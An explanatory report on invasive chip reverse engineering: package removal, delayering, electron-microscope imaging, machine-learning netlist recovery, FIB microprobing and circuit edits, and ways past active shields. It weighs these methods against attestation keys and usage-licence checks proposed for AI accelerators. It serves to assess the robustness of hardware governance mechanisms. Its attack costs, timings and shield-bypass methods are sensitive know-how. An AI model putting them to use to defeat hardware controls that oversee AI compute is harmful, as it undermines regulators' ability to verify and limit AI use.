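# Invasive reverse engineering of chips: what state, criminal and hobbyist laboratories can do, and what it means for protected AI accelerators

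## How a chip keeps a secret and what an invasive attack is

Invasive reverse engineering means opening a chip, imaging its layers, and touching or rewiring its circuits to learn how it works or to read the data stored on it. Most of the equipment comes from failure analysis, the branch of the semiconductor industry that finds out why a new chip malfunctions. An engineer debugging a design needs to watch signals anywhere on the chip and sometimes to change the wiring. An attacker needs the same abilities, as the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov pointed out in *Semi-invasive attacks* (2005).

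For decades the usual targets of invasive attacks were pay-TV cards, bank cards and game consoles. AI accelerators, the large chips that train and run AI models, are now discussed as targets too, because some policy proposals would give them governance features that report on, restrict or license their use. The likely attacker would then be the chip's owner, who can keep it in a lab for as long as the attack takes.

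### From the package to the transistors

The visible part of a chip is its package, which on a small chip is a block of black epoxy resin. The package encloses the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. Removing the package to expose the die is called decapsulation.

Manufacturers build a die from the bottom up. The transistors, which are tiny switches, sit in the surface of the silicon. Above them are layers of metal wiring, separated by insulator and connected by vertical metal plugs. A hard coat of silicon oxide or nitride, the passivation layer, seals the top. The opposite face of the die, called the back side, is plain silicon. A circuit's netlist is a list of all its components and the connections between them. Nobody can read the netlist off the top of a modern die, because the upper wiring hides everything under it. Skorobogatov estimated that metal covered 99% of the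 surface of the multilayer chips of 2005. But silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so someone with a suitable microscope can see the transistors from the back side.

Feature size matters as much as layering. Smartcard chips of the late 1990s had two metal layers and features of 0.5 to 1 micrometre, which an ordinary optical microscope can resolve. *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010), by the security engineer Christopher Tarnovsky, lists features under 220 nanometres and four or more metal layers among the difficulties of an invasive attack. The newest accelerators are made on process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology) with single-digit nanometre names. These names no longer match any one dimension on the die, but the features are far too small to resolve with visible light.

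### Where the code and the keys sit

A die usually carries several kinds of memory, which differ in the physical thing that makes a bit a 0 or a 1.

| Memory | What makes the bit | When it gets its contents | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask ROM | A transistor, contact or metal link, present or absent | During manufacture, as part of the die's own pattern | The first code to run at power-on |
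| Flash | Electric charge on an insulated gate | Many times, including after sale | Programs and data that need updates |
| Fuse | A thin conductor, whole or ruptured | Once | Serial numbers, settings, keys |
| Antifuse | A thin insulator, whole or ruptured so that it conducts | Once | Serial numbers, settings, keys |
| Battery-backed SRAM | The state of a small transistor circuit under constant power | Many times | Keys in high-security modules |

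In most mask ROM and many fuses, each bit is a visible part of the chip's structure, so an attacker who strips the die down to the right layer can photograph it. Flash stores a bit as a tiny charge, which such a photograph doesn't show. Researchers have recovered data from antifuses, which long had the best reputation of the permanent memories. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this on a commodity microcontroller with a focused ion beam (FIB), an instrument that images, cuts and deposits material on a die with a narrow beam of ions. The simplest form of the attack gives only a partial reading, because the contents of two neighbouring rows come out merged. Skorobogatov's 2005 judgement that identifying an antifuse's state was virtually impossible is therefore out of date, as are the similar claims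 vendors made for years.

Battery-backed SRAM loses its contents when the power is cut, so a sensor that detects tampering can trigger an erasure at once. The battery makes the device bigger and adds maintenance, but a chip without one can't respond to tampering until somebody switches it on. An attacker could therefore disable a smartcard's erasure circuit before applying power.

### What the stored keys are for

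Most of the schemes that matter here use digital signatures, which need a private key to make them and a matching public key that anyone can use to check them.

Secure boot is the simplest use. Many processors load their software from a separate memory chip, which an attacker can unsolder and copy or rewrite. Zonenberg and colleagues describe a common microcontroller arrangement in which permanent code on the die fetches a signed and encrypted program, checks the signature with one stored key, decrypts the program with another, and runs it. The protected store for these keys is part of the chip's root of trust. An attacker would want to replace the signature-checking key or make the chip skip the check, but would gain nothing by reading that key, because it is public by design. The attacker would want to read the decryption key in order to study the program.

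Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it runs. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software at launch and signs it, and a chain of certificates links that signature to the manufacturer. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, this lets a remote party check what is running before trusting it. NVIDIA's H100 AI accelerator already supports attestation. According to the reconstruction in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), the factory burns a unique identity key into the H100's fuses, and the chip combines a fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. Any attestation depends on the private key staying inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an adversary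 with a copy of the key could report false information.

Usage licences for AI chips are still a proposal. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version in which a regulator signs a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the named identity matches its own, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then counts down the allowed cycles as it works, and stops at zero until it has a new licence.

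Unlike attestation, the licence check needs no secret inside the chip, because the regulator's private key stays with the regulator. The chip must still protect the integrity of its identity number, the record of used licences, the meter, and the circuit or code that halts the chip. An attacker gains little by only reading these, but may be able to use the chip freely after changing any one of them, provided that the chip still works.

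### Non-invasive, semi-invasive and invasive attacks

Whether the chip still works after an attack depends largely on how deep the attacker has to go. In 1999, Kömmerling and Kuhn's *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* introduced the basic division between attacks that touch the die and attacks that leave the chip whole.

Non-invasive attacks leave the package closed. The attacker looks for software flaws, measures the current that the chip draws, or disturbs its supply voltage or clock so that it makes a useful error, a technique known as fault injection. The tools are ordinary electronics equipment, such as an oscilloscope, a signal generator and a power supply. In his 2005 scale of protection levels, Skorobogatov put the cost of equipment for attacking microcontrollers with such weaknesses at no more than £3,000. The chip survives, and the attack often leaves no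 trace. Kömmerling and Kuhn found that once an attacker has worked out the method for one type of smartcard, repeating it on another card of the same type usually takes seconds. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) summarises a review that found these methods have also been getting cheaper.

Two years after the original division, Skorobogatov, in *Semi-Invasive Attacks*, gave the name "semi-invasive" to methods that fall between invasive and non-invasive. The attacker opens the package but leaves the passivation layer intact and makes no electrical contact with the wires. He uses ultraviolet lamps and lasers to disturb the circuit, and infrared cameras and scanning microscopes to see inside it. The cheapest set-up in Skorobogatov's 2005 thesis was an off-the-shelf microscope with a camera flash or a laser pointer. According to his summary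 in *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019), these attacks usually leave traces, but the chip stays fully operational in most cases.

Invasive attacks go through the passivation layer. In microprobing, the attacker places fine needles on the internal wires to read or drive signals while the chip runs. A circuit edit cuts or adds connections on the finished die, usually with a focused ion beam (FIB). Delayering removes the layers one at a time to image each of them. Kömmerling and Kuhn priced a microprobing workstation at tens of thousands of dollars, and a luxurious one at over a hundred thousand. They thought a patient buyer could assemble the necessary tools from second-hand parts for under ten thousand. A modern FIB then cost less than half a million dollars, over a hundred organisations had one, and companies rented out time on theirs for a few hundred dollars an hour. By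 2005 old FIB models were on sale second-hand for under £50,000. All these prices are for chips with features many times larger than those of a current accelerator, so they are a better guide to how the trade works than to what an attack would cost today.

Invasive work always leaves traces. Delayering destroys the chip, while microprobing marks it but usually doesn't stop it from running. There is little evidence about how large accelerators fare. Gu and colleagues exclude decapsulation from the threat model of their H100 study because, they say, the dense packaging makes it risky, "with a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon". This is a reasoned assumption, but they don't report testing it.

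How much it matters if an attack destroys the chip depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who copies a private attestation key from a ruined chip can use it to sign false reports until the manufacturer revokes it, but gains nothing by defeating the licence on a chip that no longer works. The traces an attack leaves matter only if somebody looks for them. Tamper-evident designs are meant for such inspection, because an attempt to open or alter the device leaves marks that an inspector can find.

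Invasive attacks are the most expensive class, but they can lead to the cheapest attacks. They need little prior knowledge of the target, whereas non-invasive attacks need a lot. Attackers therefore often begin by taking a chip apart, then use what they learn to devise a quick method that leaves the package closed. Kömmerling and Kuhn had seen this happen many times in the pay-TV piracy market. A protected chip that only an expensive laboratory can open may be broken with cheap equipment a year later if the laboratory finds a flaw and the method spreads.

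### The first success and the repeats

Any estimate of the effort an attack needs has to separate the first chip from later ones. The identification phase is the work of finding an attack and making it succeed once, and the exploitation phase is the work of repeating it on another chip of the same kind. European security certification scores the two phases separately, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips.

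Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon security chip is an example. The chip's family included Trusted Platform Modules, which hold keys for personal computers. Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) reports that he bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece to practise on, stripped and imaged their layers, and planned a way through the wire mesh that covers the circuit. This took six months, and he estimated that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially. Once he had worked out the technique, he could reach the data in another chip in six or seven hours. He also told CBS News that the technique would work on every Infineon chip based on the same design. The figures are his own, and Infineon had not commented when Route Fifty published them.

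Six months of full-time research is about 1,000 hours. At six and a half hours a chip, repeating the attack takes more time in total than the original research after about 150 chips. A thousand chips would take 6,500 hours, or more than three working years for one person at one machine. The time per chip hardly mattered to a pay-TV pirate, who could put the secrets from one card into any number of clones. It matters a great deal if every chip has its own identity and licence record and the attacker wants to use thousands of them. Petrie likewise ranks cheap attacks that scale to thousands of chips as the most important to stop, ahead of those that need delicate work on each chip.

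### Three attackers

A hobbyist works alone or with a few others in their spare time, using private money and whatever tools they can buy used, borrow or hire. A criminal group attacks for profit, pays for skills and laboratory time, and has reason to stop when the cost exceeds what it expects to earn. A state laboratory works for a government, has salaried specialists and its own instruments, and does not need the attack to pay for itself.

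*CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that involve reverse engineering, assigns low-complexity attacks to hobbyists, medium ones to unspecialised laboratories and high ones to specialised laboratories. Its extreme grade is for attackers with unlimited resources, such as states. An older IBM classification, described in Skorobogatov's thesis, ranks attackers from clever outsiders through knowledgeable insiders to funded organisations, which may recruit the insiders. Neither scale has a separate category for criminals. A criminal group could fall at any of the laboratory levels, depending on whom it can hire.

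Money can't be the only advantage each attacker has over the one below if an hour on a FIB cost a few hundred dollars as long ago as 1999. The other advantages could be skill, inside documents, spare chips to ruin, or enough machines and operators to repeat a delicate job a thousand times.

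## Opening the package and recovering the circuit from images

The identification phase of an attack on an unfamiliar chip usually starts with taking apart a few unpowered samples. The attacker images every layer and, if the work goes well, recovers a netlist that can be used to find the circuits that handle keys, checks and alarms. The attacker then uses the netlist to plan attacks on other chips of the same kind, which have to keep working.

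Most public research on opening chips and recovering their circuits from images is defensive, such as checking whether someone in the supply chain has added malicious circuitry, but an attacker would follow the same steps. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers from more than two decades of this research. They estimate that sample preparation and imaging equipment for serious work costs millions of dollars, although some individual steps are cheap.

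### Removing the package

Most packages are plastic, and laboratories usually remove them with acid. Some packages have a top that comes off mechanically, and a milling machine can open the metal lid that covers several dies in an advanced package. Asadi's lecture in *IC Reverse Engineering* (2021) distinguishes selective from non-selective decapsulation, and front-side from back-side access. Selective decapsulation exposes the die but keeps its electrical connections, so the chip can still run. An attacker who only wants pictures can strip the die bare, which is easier.

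Opening the package is the cheapest step. As a rough assumption, basic equipment with proper fume extraction costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars, an automatic machine costs tens of thousands, and opening a plastic package takes minutes to hours. The usual failures are a cracked or scratched die and residue that later hides part of the circuit. Replacing a ruined sample costs little for a microcontroller but can cost tens of thousands of dollars for an AI accelerator. However, imaging doesn't need a working chip, so the owner of a large data centre could presumably practise on accelerators that have already failed.

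### Taking off the layers

Laboratories often sacrifice one die first by cutting straight down through it. The cut face shows each layer's thickness and composition, which helps them choose a method for the next die.

Wet etching dissolves a layer in a liquid. It is cheap and treats the whole die at once, but it attacks some materials faster than others and can etch sideways under the wires. Mechanical polishing is also cheap and works on any material, but it tends to wear the edges of the die faster than the middle. Plasma etching removes material with reactive gas in a vacuum chamber and gives better control over depth. Ion milling knocks atoms off the surface with a beam of ions, which offers the finest control but is usually the slowest method. Many laboratories combine several of these methods. A polishing machine might cost a few thousand dollars and an ion-beam system several hundred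 thousand or more, but these figures are again assumptions, since prices depend heavily on the equipment's age and condition.

The hard part of removing a chip's layers is keeping the surface flat. *Homogenous Delayering*, a talk from a Fraunhofer laboratory in Germany that works on chips down to 7 nanometres, gives the thickness of modern layers as some tens of nanometres. The operator has to remove each layer evenly across several millimetres. For a 50-nanometre layer on a die 5 millimetres wide, that is like shaving one millimetre off a field 100 metres long without cutting any deeper. For a square die of 800 square millimetres, about the size of the largest accelerators, the field would be more than 500 metres long. Areas with different wiring patterns also wear away at different speeds, which makes the surface harder to keep flat.

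The operator also has to know when to stop, and checks the surface with a microscope or a sensor during the work. Stopping too early leaves residue over the wires, while stopping too late removes part of the next layer. The test images in *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) show vias (the vertical plugs between layers) that had come out by accident and metal lines with only their outlines left. Once a layer is gone, the operator cannot try again on that die. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

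Industry is well ahead of the universities in this work. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the layers of entire 10-nanometre chips from the back side with a chemically assisted ion beam. The team came from Varioscale, a Californian company, and the defence contractor L3Harris. Karadağ and colleagues could plot the process node for 40 academic papers. Most of these dealt with chips between 180 and 28 nanometres, and only four with nodes of 22 nanometres or below. None covered the newest type of transistor, in production since about 2022. Another 39 papers didn't disclose the node.

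### How long the imaging takes

An optical microscope can resolve features down to about 200 nanometres, according to *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (Vijayakumar, Patil and colleagues, 2019). It is cheap and fast, and a colour photograph of the top layer can show where the memories are. For smaller features the attacker needs a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and records the electrons that come back. Metal returns more of them than the insulator around it, so wires look bright on a dark background. No good public price list exists for these instruments, but a fair assumption is tens of thousands of dollars for a usable second-hand one and several hundred thousand to over a million for a new high-resolution model. Vijayakumar and colleagues observed that prices had fallen and that many research laboratories owned one.

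Microscope time is easy to estimate from the die area. The estimates in the table below are for a microscope that images 15 layers at 10 million pixels per second without stopping. The pixels are either 10 nanometres, enough for wires about 40 nanometres wide, or 5 nanometres, for 20-nanometre wires. Both sizes put about four pixels across a wire.

| Die area | Pixel size | Pixels per layer | Microscope hours per layer | Days for 15 layers |
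| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 cm² | 10 nm | 1 trillion | 28 | 17 |
| 1 cm² | 5 nm | 4 trillion | 111 | 69 |
| 800 mm² | 10 nm | 8 trillion | 222 | 139 |
| 800 mm² | 5 nm | 32 trillion | 889 | 556 |

The bottom row overestimates the time needed for the upper layers, which have much wider wires that the attacker can image with coarser pixels. If only five layers need 5-nanometre pixels and the other ten need only 20-nanometre pixels, the large die takes about 5,000 hours, or 208 days. Ten microscopes, each with its own sample, would finish in three weeks. But the estimate leaves out the time for moving between images and refocusing, and the overlap between neighbouring images. A 10% overlap in each direction adds nearly a quarter to the imaging time.

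Published work has been on a much smaller scale. Gehrmann and colleagues write that imaging a chip often produces hundreds of gigabytes, and that sample preparation and imaging can take weeks to months, even on the chips that academics study. At one byte per pixel, 300 gigabytes would cover ten layers of a 3-square-millimetre die with 10-nanometre pixels, whereas one fine layer of the large die would fill 32 terabytes.

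X-rays might one day make delayering unnecessary. The forum thread *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* quotes a 2023 judgement that X-ray methods could image all the wiring without destroying the chip, but that the research was still at an early stage.

### Joining the pictures and recognising the wires

A typical electron-microscope image is about 10,000 pixels on each side. With 5-nanometre pixels, it covers a square 50 micrometres wide, so imaging one layer takes 40,000 images for a 1-square-centimetre die and 320,000 for the large die. Software lines up neighbouring tiles by comparing the strip where they overlap, then adjusts the whole mosaic so that small errors don't build up across it. It then stacks the layers by matching reference points and warping the images to fit. Misplacing a tile by three pixels, or 15 nanometres, may be enough to make a wire appear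 to touch its neighbour or miss the via underneath.

Next, the software has to decide which pixels are wire. People used to do this by eye, first on printed images and later on a screen. In 2009 Torrance and James wrote in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* that the growing complexity of chips had already made simple teardowns obsolete. They worked for Chipworks, a Canadian company that took chips apart for customers. Machine learning has since taken over much of the tracing, but it used to need new hand-labelled examples for almost every chip, because a layer's appearance varies with the manufacturer, the delayering and the microscope settings.

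Gehrmann and colleagues made the best-documented recent attempt to get round this. They took Segment Anything Model 2, a general image-recognition model from Meta, and trained it further on images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with nodes from about 200 down to 20 nanometres. They counted only mistakes that would change the circuit: broken wires, wires wrongly joined, wires missed and wires invented. Without the extra training, the model's errors equalled 75.6% of the number of wires, which made it useless. Counting circuit errors is a much harsher test than counting pixels. U-Net, an older type of network, got 96.6% of pixels right and the retrained model 97.2%, but U-Net made about six times as many circuit errors, because a bridge a few pixels wide is enough to short two wires.

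| Tool | Errors per wire, chips seen in training | Errors per wire, new chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAMSEM (Gehrmann and colleagues) | 0.72% | 5.53% |
| SAMIC, an earlier adaptation of Meta's model | 5.98% | 27.16% |
| DeepLabV3, a standard network | 6.01% | 24.77% |

The right-hand column applies to an attacker facing an unfamiliar chip. An error rate of 5.53% means about 55,000 mistakes per million wires in the images, which would take a person over 900 hours to correct at one minute each. Labelling some images of the new chip and retraining the model might bring the rate closer to 0.7%, or about 120 hours of correction. The new chips in this test also had poorer images, so part of the gap is due to bad delayering rather than a weakness of the model. These figures cover only metal lines, since the model doesn't detect vias or transistors.

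The model takes 0.92 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 to process a patch of 512 by 512 pixels. At that speed, a single fine layer of the large die would take about three and a half years on one H100, or 13 days on a hundred. This much computing would be a serious obstacle for most attackers, but someone who wants to break the controls on their own AI accelerators probably has a hundred available.

Accuracy on new chips was still improving as the team added more chips to the training set, so having more training data is an advantage. Universities are short of it. Gehrmann and colleagues published their model but, for legal reasons, could not publish the images of 13 of the 14 chips. To get round the shortage, *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) tries artificial images, and *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in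 Hardware Assurance* (2026) has laboratories train a shared model without showing each other their images. A commercial or state laboratory with a large private archive wouldn't have this problem, so its tools may well be better than the published ones, though this is an inference that outsiders cannot check.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest public test of how accuracy changes with the process node. One group made small changes to the designs of four chips, and the other tried to find them by comparing the original design files with electron-microscope images of the chips. The chips were made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre nodes (IACR, 2022). The searchers missed changes only on the smallest chips, according to the Horst Görtz Institute's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The team thought that a clean room and a microscope built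 for imaging chips would have helped. An attacker has no design file to compare with, and so has a harder job than these searchers did.

### Turning wires into a circuit that makes sense

Engineers build most digital logic from a library of small circuits called standard cells, and use each cell thousands or millions of times. This repetition helps the attacker a great deal, because software that recognizes a cell's shape can find every copy on the die, and an analyst needs to work out its function only once. The attacker then follows the wires and vias between cells to recover the netlist.

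Designers can exploit the same step to mislead an attacker. Some cells contain transistors that are permanently on or off but look normal under an electron microscope, so a gate appears to combine two signals when it ignores one of them. Fan, Koblah and Forte (2025), in *Designing with Deception*, knew of no published case of anyone breaking a circuit made of such cells. But their threat model assumes that sensors on the chip stop optical measurements of the running circuit, and it doesn't consider fault injection. Vijayakumar and colleagues list an electron-microscope technique that can reveal the treatment of the silicon on which some disguises depend. Disguised cells probably slow the attacker down and require extra measurements, but it would be risky to count on more than that.

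Even a perfect netlist is hard to read, because it has no names, no comments and no boundaries between one unit and the next. Researchers call it a "sea of gates". Analysis programs look for regularities in it. For instance, the bits of one register usually share a control signal, and circuits that handle neighbouring bits of a number have nearly the same structure. Ciphers repeat the same operations in a recognisable pattern, which one program from 2024 uses to find them. An analyst who has guessed what a block does can use a mathematical solver to check whether the guess is exactly right.

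Karadağ and colleagues found good methods for grouping gates and identifying common blocks, but very few for the later step of working out what the whole circuit does. Their review found no fully automatic way to get from images to an explanation of the circuit. Most analysis programs are designed for error-free netlists, which real imaging never produces, and many need manually adjusted settings. The team tried to rerun the 18 papers that had working tools and testable results, but could reproduce the main results of only seven. Their last search for papers was in December 2025, so the review doesn't cover anything AI agents did with netlists in 2026. Working out what a whole circuit does is more like reading unfamiliar software than microscopy, and automation may advance fastest there.

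### Finding the block that matters

Few attackers need the whole netlist. Somebody who wants to read a key or disable a licence check needs the key store, the circuit that makes the decision and the wires between them. Vijayakumar and colleagues rank six goals from easiest to hardest. The easiest is measuring the manufacturing process, and a commercial report with such measurements for Intel's 22-nanometre chips once cost $16,000. Locating sensitive wires comes second, recovering every gate comes fifth, and producing a complete layout from which a factory could make copies comes last.

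If the relevant block takes up 1% of the 800-square-millimetre die, imaging only that block cuts the microscope time from 208 days to about two, assuming the same mix of fine and coarse layers as before. The surface has to stay flat over only 8 square millimetres, and there are a hundredth as many wires to correct. Large accelerators consist mostly of arithmetic units and memory repeated many times, so the size of the die protects the security circuits much less than one would expect from the table of imaging times.

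The attacker still has to find the block, and can do so by observing the chip while it runs. *Modulation to the Rescue* (Saß, Seifert and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways of doing this on a recent Intel chipset, the companion chip to a PC's main processor. Both rely on a complex chip having separate power supplies for different parts of the circuit. The team varied one supply in a regular rhythm and looked for the places on the die that responded at the same rhythm.

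In thermal imaging, an infrared camera records tiny changes in the chip's temperature. These are far too small to detect in a single picture, so the equipment adds up many cycles and keeps only the changes that repeat with each cycle. In laser imaging, a microscope scans the back of the chip with infrared light, and the reflection from the circuit changes slightly with the voltage. Both methods need a working chip, and opening the package for the laser can destroy the chip. Thermal imaging usually works through a closed package too, but the picture is blurrier.

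| | Thermal imaging | Laser imaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of set-up | About $200,000 | At least $1 million |
| Time for the whole die | A few hours | About a day |
| Area left to search, core logic | 15.4% | 10.9% |

The circuits for USB connections were easier to isolate and covered only 1.2% of the die. The team calculated how much time a narrower search could save an attacker who wants to aim a laser at a running circuit but doesn't know where. The die measures 8 by 12 millimetres, so a single pass at one-micrometre spacing covers 96 million positions and takes 111 days at a tenth of a second each. Searching 10.9% of the area takes 12 days, and searching 1.2% takes a little over one day. Saß and colleagues add that renting the equipment, or hiring a failure analyst who has it, costs much less than buying it.

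The method depends on how the designer laid out the power supplies. A security block that shares a supply with everything around it won't stand out, and the team did not single out the chipset's own security processor, the obvious target. They also had to build a circuit board to control each supply separately, because ordinary mainboards tie several together. Still, without knowing the chip's layout beforehand, they ruled out nearly nine-tenths of the chip for the core logic within about a day of scanning. An attacker can then delayer a second sample and image only the remaining area.

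## Touching and rewiring live circuits, and the shields meant to stop it

Images of a delayered chip show which wires carry a key, but often not the key's value. Many protected chips store their keys and programs in encrypted form, or as electric charge that a photograph doesn't show. The processor still needs the plain values, which travel along metal wires as voltages. An attacker can read them by probing the right wire while the chip is running. Cutting the wire and connecting it elsewhere can change what the chip does.

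### Reading a wire with a needle

A probing station is a microscope with small mechanical arms that lower fine needles onto a die. Chipmakers use it to test production samples. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, the Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson describes how pay-TV pirates turned to probing once broadcasters had blocked easier attacks. Attackers usually target the bus, a group of wires that carries instructions and data between the processor and the memory. A recording of the whole bus shows the program as it runs. With common ciphers such as AES and RSA, an attacker can work out the key from a recording of one bus wire, unless the chip disguises its calculations.

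A needle can also hold a wire at a fixed voltage. Oliver Kömmerling used this to stop a smartcard's processor from jumping to other parts of its program. The processor then stepped through the memory from one end to the other and put the contents on the bus. To prevent this attack, some later chips have watchdog timers that reset the chip unless the program restarts the timers every few thousand instructions.

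Needles alone work only on wires that are large and close to the surface. On chips with features above 0.35 micrometres, a laser can cut through the covering layers, according to *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Anti-probing Solutions* by Wang, Shi and colleagues. For smaller features, the usual tool is a focused ion beam (FIB).

### How an ion beam cuts and connects

A focused ion beam (FIB) machine fires ions (charged atoms), usually gallium, at the die. At low beam current it works as a microscope. At higher current the ions knock atoms off the surface and dig a hole, a process called milling. To add material, the operator releases a gas just above the surface. The beam breaks the gas molecules apart where it strikes, leaving behind an insulator or a metal such as platinum or tungsten.

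A gallium beam's spot can be less than 10 nanometres wide, but the ions are so heavy that they are hard to control at that scale. Wang and colleagues put the practical resolution at a little under 100 nanometres. Helium beams can work at about 5 nanometres, but they remove material much more slowly.

To reach a buried wire, the attacker finds its position on a sacrificed sample, then mills a hole at the same position on an intact chip. The hole may pass through other wires, and filling it directly with metal would short them together. So the attacker fills it with insulator first, mills a narrower hole through the middle and fills that with metal. A metal pad on top, a few micrometres wide, is large enough for the needle to touch.

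The chip must still work after all this, because the key is on the bus only while the chip runs. One short between two metal layers can end the attempt. Charge from the beam also builds up on the die. Some chips have hard coatings of silicon carbide or boron nitride that force the operator to work slowly to avoid damage. The needle adds an electrical load that the wire's driver was not designed for, which may make the signal too slow or too weak for the chip to read correctly. The attacker also has to line up the recording with the chip's clock, which is harder if the chip generates its own clock.

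An edit that changes what the chip does, such as disabling a licence check, has to hold for years at full speed, whereas someone reading a key needs the chip to run for perhaps an hour with a needle attached. The wires on the newest chips are also far smaller than those in any of the published cases below.

### What a FIB costs

*RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, the white paper by Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) on their antifuse attack, puts the price of a FIB at several hundred thousand dollars and its running costs at tens of thousands a year. Renting is much cheaper for occasional use. The University of Washington has charged companies $286 an hour since November 2025, plus $175 for a staff member. NC State has charged outside customers $263 an hour since June 2026. Virginia Tech's *Instrument Rates* (2025) lists the lowest price of the three, at $102 an hour plus $92 for staff.

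These prices have hardly changed since 1999, so access has become cheaper after inflation. In 2013 the US standards institute NIST offered two instruments for hire at $254 and $325 an hour, and its *Nanofab Usage Fee Schedule* listed circuit editing among their uses.

If a new FIB costs $500,000, lasts ten years and costs $50,000 a year to run, owning it costs $100,000 a year. The same money would rent about 350 hours at the University of Washington's machine rate, or nearly nine working weeks. Buying is cheaper only for someone who needs more time than that each year. An attacker with one chip to open would do better to rent, so the price of the instrument keeps out very few people with a serious reason to use it.

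Skilled operators are harder to find than instruments to rent. The hourly rates are for general-purpose instruments, and the staff who run them may never have edited a live circuit. Some of the work also requires powering the chip inside the FIB's vacuum chamber, which a university laboratory may not be set up to do.

### Shields and sensors

An active shield is a mesh of monitored wires over the circuit that triggers an alarm when the wires are cut or altered. Anderson credits STMicroelectronics with the first, in 1995. Its single sensing wire zigzagged across the top of the die between grounded lines. The chip checked the wire as soon as it had power, and overwrote its keys if it found a break or a short.

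Many newer designs send a changing digital pattern through a set of parallel wires and set off an alarm if it doesn't match a copy sent through a lower layer. The pattern has to be unpredictable, or an attacker could cut the mesh and supply the expected signals from outside. Analog shields measure electrical properties such as capacitance or delay, which change slightly when somebody nicks a wire or touches it with a needle. But these properties also vary with temperature and from chip to chip, so analog shields are less reliable.

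A mesh can detect tampering, but the chip also has to respond to the alarm. *Infineon / ST Mesh Comparison* (2010), a post on the blog of the security company IOActive, compares two chips of about the same generation. Infineon's mesh had 20 separate circuits in five zones, while the ST chip still had only one sensing wire. But the Infineon chip did nothing permanent if an attacker powered it up with a badly repaired mesh, so the attacker could try again. The ST chip erased its permanent memory as soon as the sensing wire showed a fault.

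Other sensors watch for the conditions that an attack creates.

| Sensor | What it is meant to catch | Usual response | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | An opened package | Alarm or reset | Attackers have published ways round it |
| Voltage | Dips and spikes meant to cause errors | Reset | Ordinary electrical noise can look similar |
| Clock frequency | A clock slowed down to make signals easier to observe | Reset | Cheap card readers have unsteady clocks |
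| Temperature | Memory frozen so that it keeps its contents without power | Erasure of the keys | Goods get very cold in transit |

The temperature sensor is needed because high-security modules keep their keys in static RAM, which can hold its contents for several seconds without power below about −20°C and for minutes in liquid nitrogen. But aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and security modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay had destroyed their keys by the time they arrived. A reset does little harm if the alarm is false, but it also does little to hinder an attacker. Erasing the keys hinders an attacker much more but also does the owner much more harm if the alarm is false, so the designer has to be surer that the alarm is real.

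These defences don't work while the power is off unless the chip has a battery, so the attacker only has to make the shield look intact when the chip next powers up. Researchers have proposed a sensor that would store the charge left by the ion beam so that the chip could read it later. Wang and colleagues question how well the sensor would cope with noise, and suggest that an attacker might be able to restore the charge before switching the chip on.

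### Getting past the mesh

Researchers have described two main ways to get through a shield without setting it off. In a bypass attack, the operator mills a hole narrow enough to fit between two shield wires. In a reroute attack, the operator connects two points on the same shield wire with new metal. The signal then takes the new path, so the operator can cut the original wire between those points without changing the signal at the far end.

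Whether a bypass is possible depends mostly on the beam's aspect ratio, which is the depth of a hole divided by its width. The width of the hole is therefore roughly the depth of the target divided by the aspect ratio. Wang and colleagues cite a ratio of about 10 for the best instruments. They turn the rule around to calculate the highest aspect ratio, R, that a shield can keep out:

R = D / (P − W − 2M − 2S)

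Here D is the depth from the shield to the target wire, P is the distance from one shield wire to the next, and W is the width of a shield wire. M is a margin for wires made slightly too wide. S is the clearance the operator must leave on each side so that the new metal doesn't disturb the shield.

One of their designs, based on an academic library for 32-nanometre chips, has its shield in the sixth metal layer. The shield wires are 56 nanometres wide and repeat every 608 nanometres, which leaves gaps of 552 nanometres. Subtracting 110 nanometres of clearance and about 6 nanometres of manufacturing margin on each side leaves room for a hole about 320 nanometres wide. The lowest wires are about 2,900 nanometres below the shield, so reaching them through a hole that narrow takes an aspect ratio of at least about 9. A FIB with an aspect ratio of 5 would make a hole 580 nanometres wide, which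 is wider than the whole gap. One with a ratio of 10 would make a 290-nanometre hole, which would fit.

The shield's position matters. Designers usually put it in the top layer, where it covers everything, but the top layers have the widest and most widely spaced wires.

| Shield layer | Highest aspect ratio kept out, 32 nm library | Highest aspect ratio kept out, 90 nm library |
| --- | --- | --- |
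| 9 (top) | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 5.6 |

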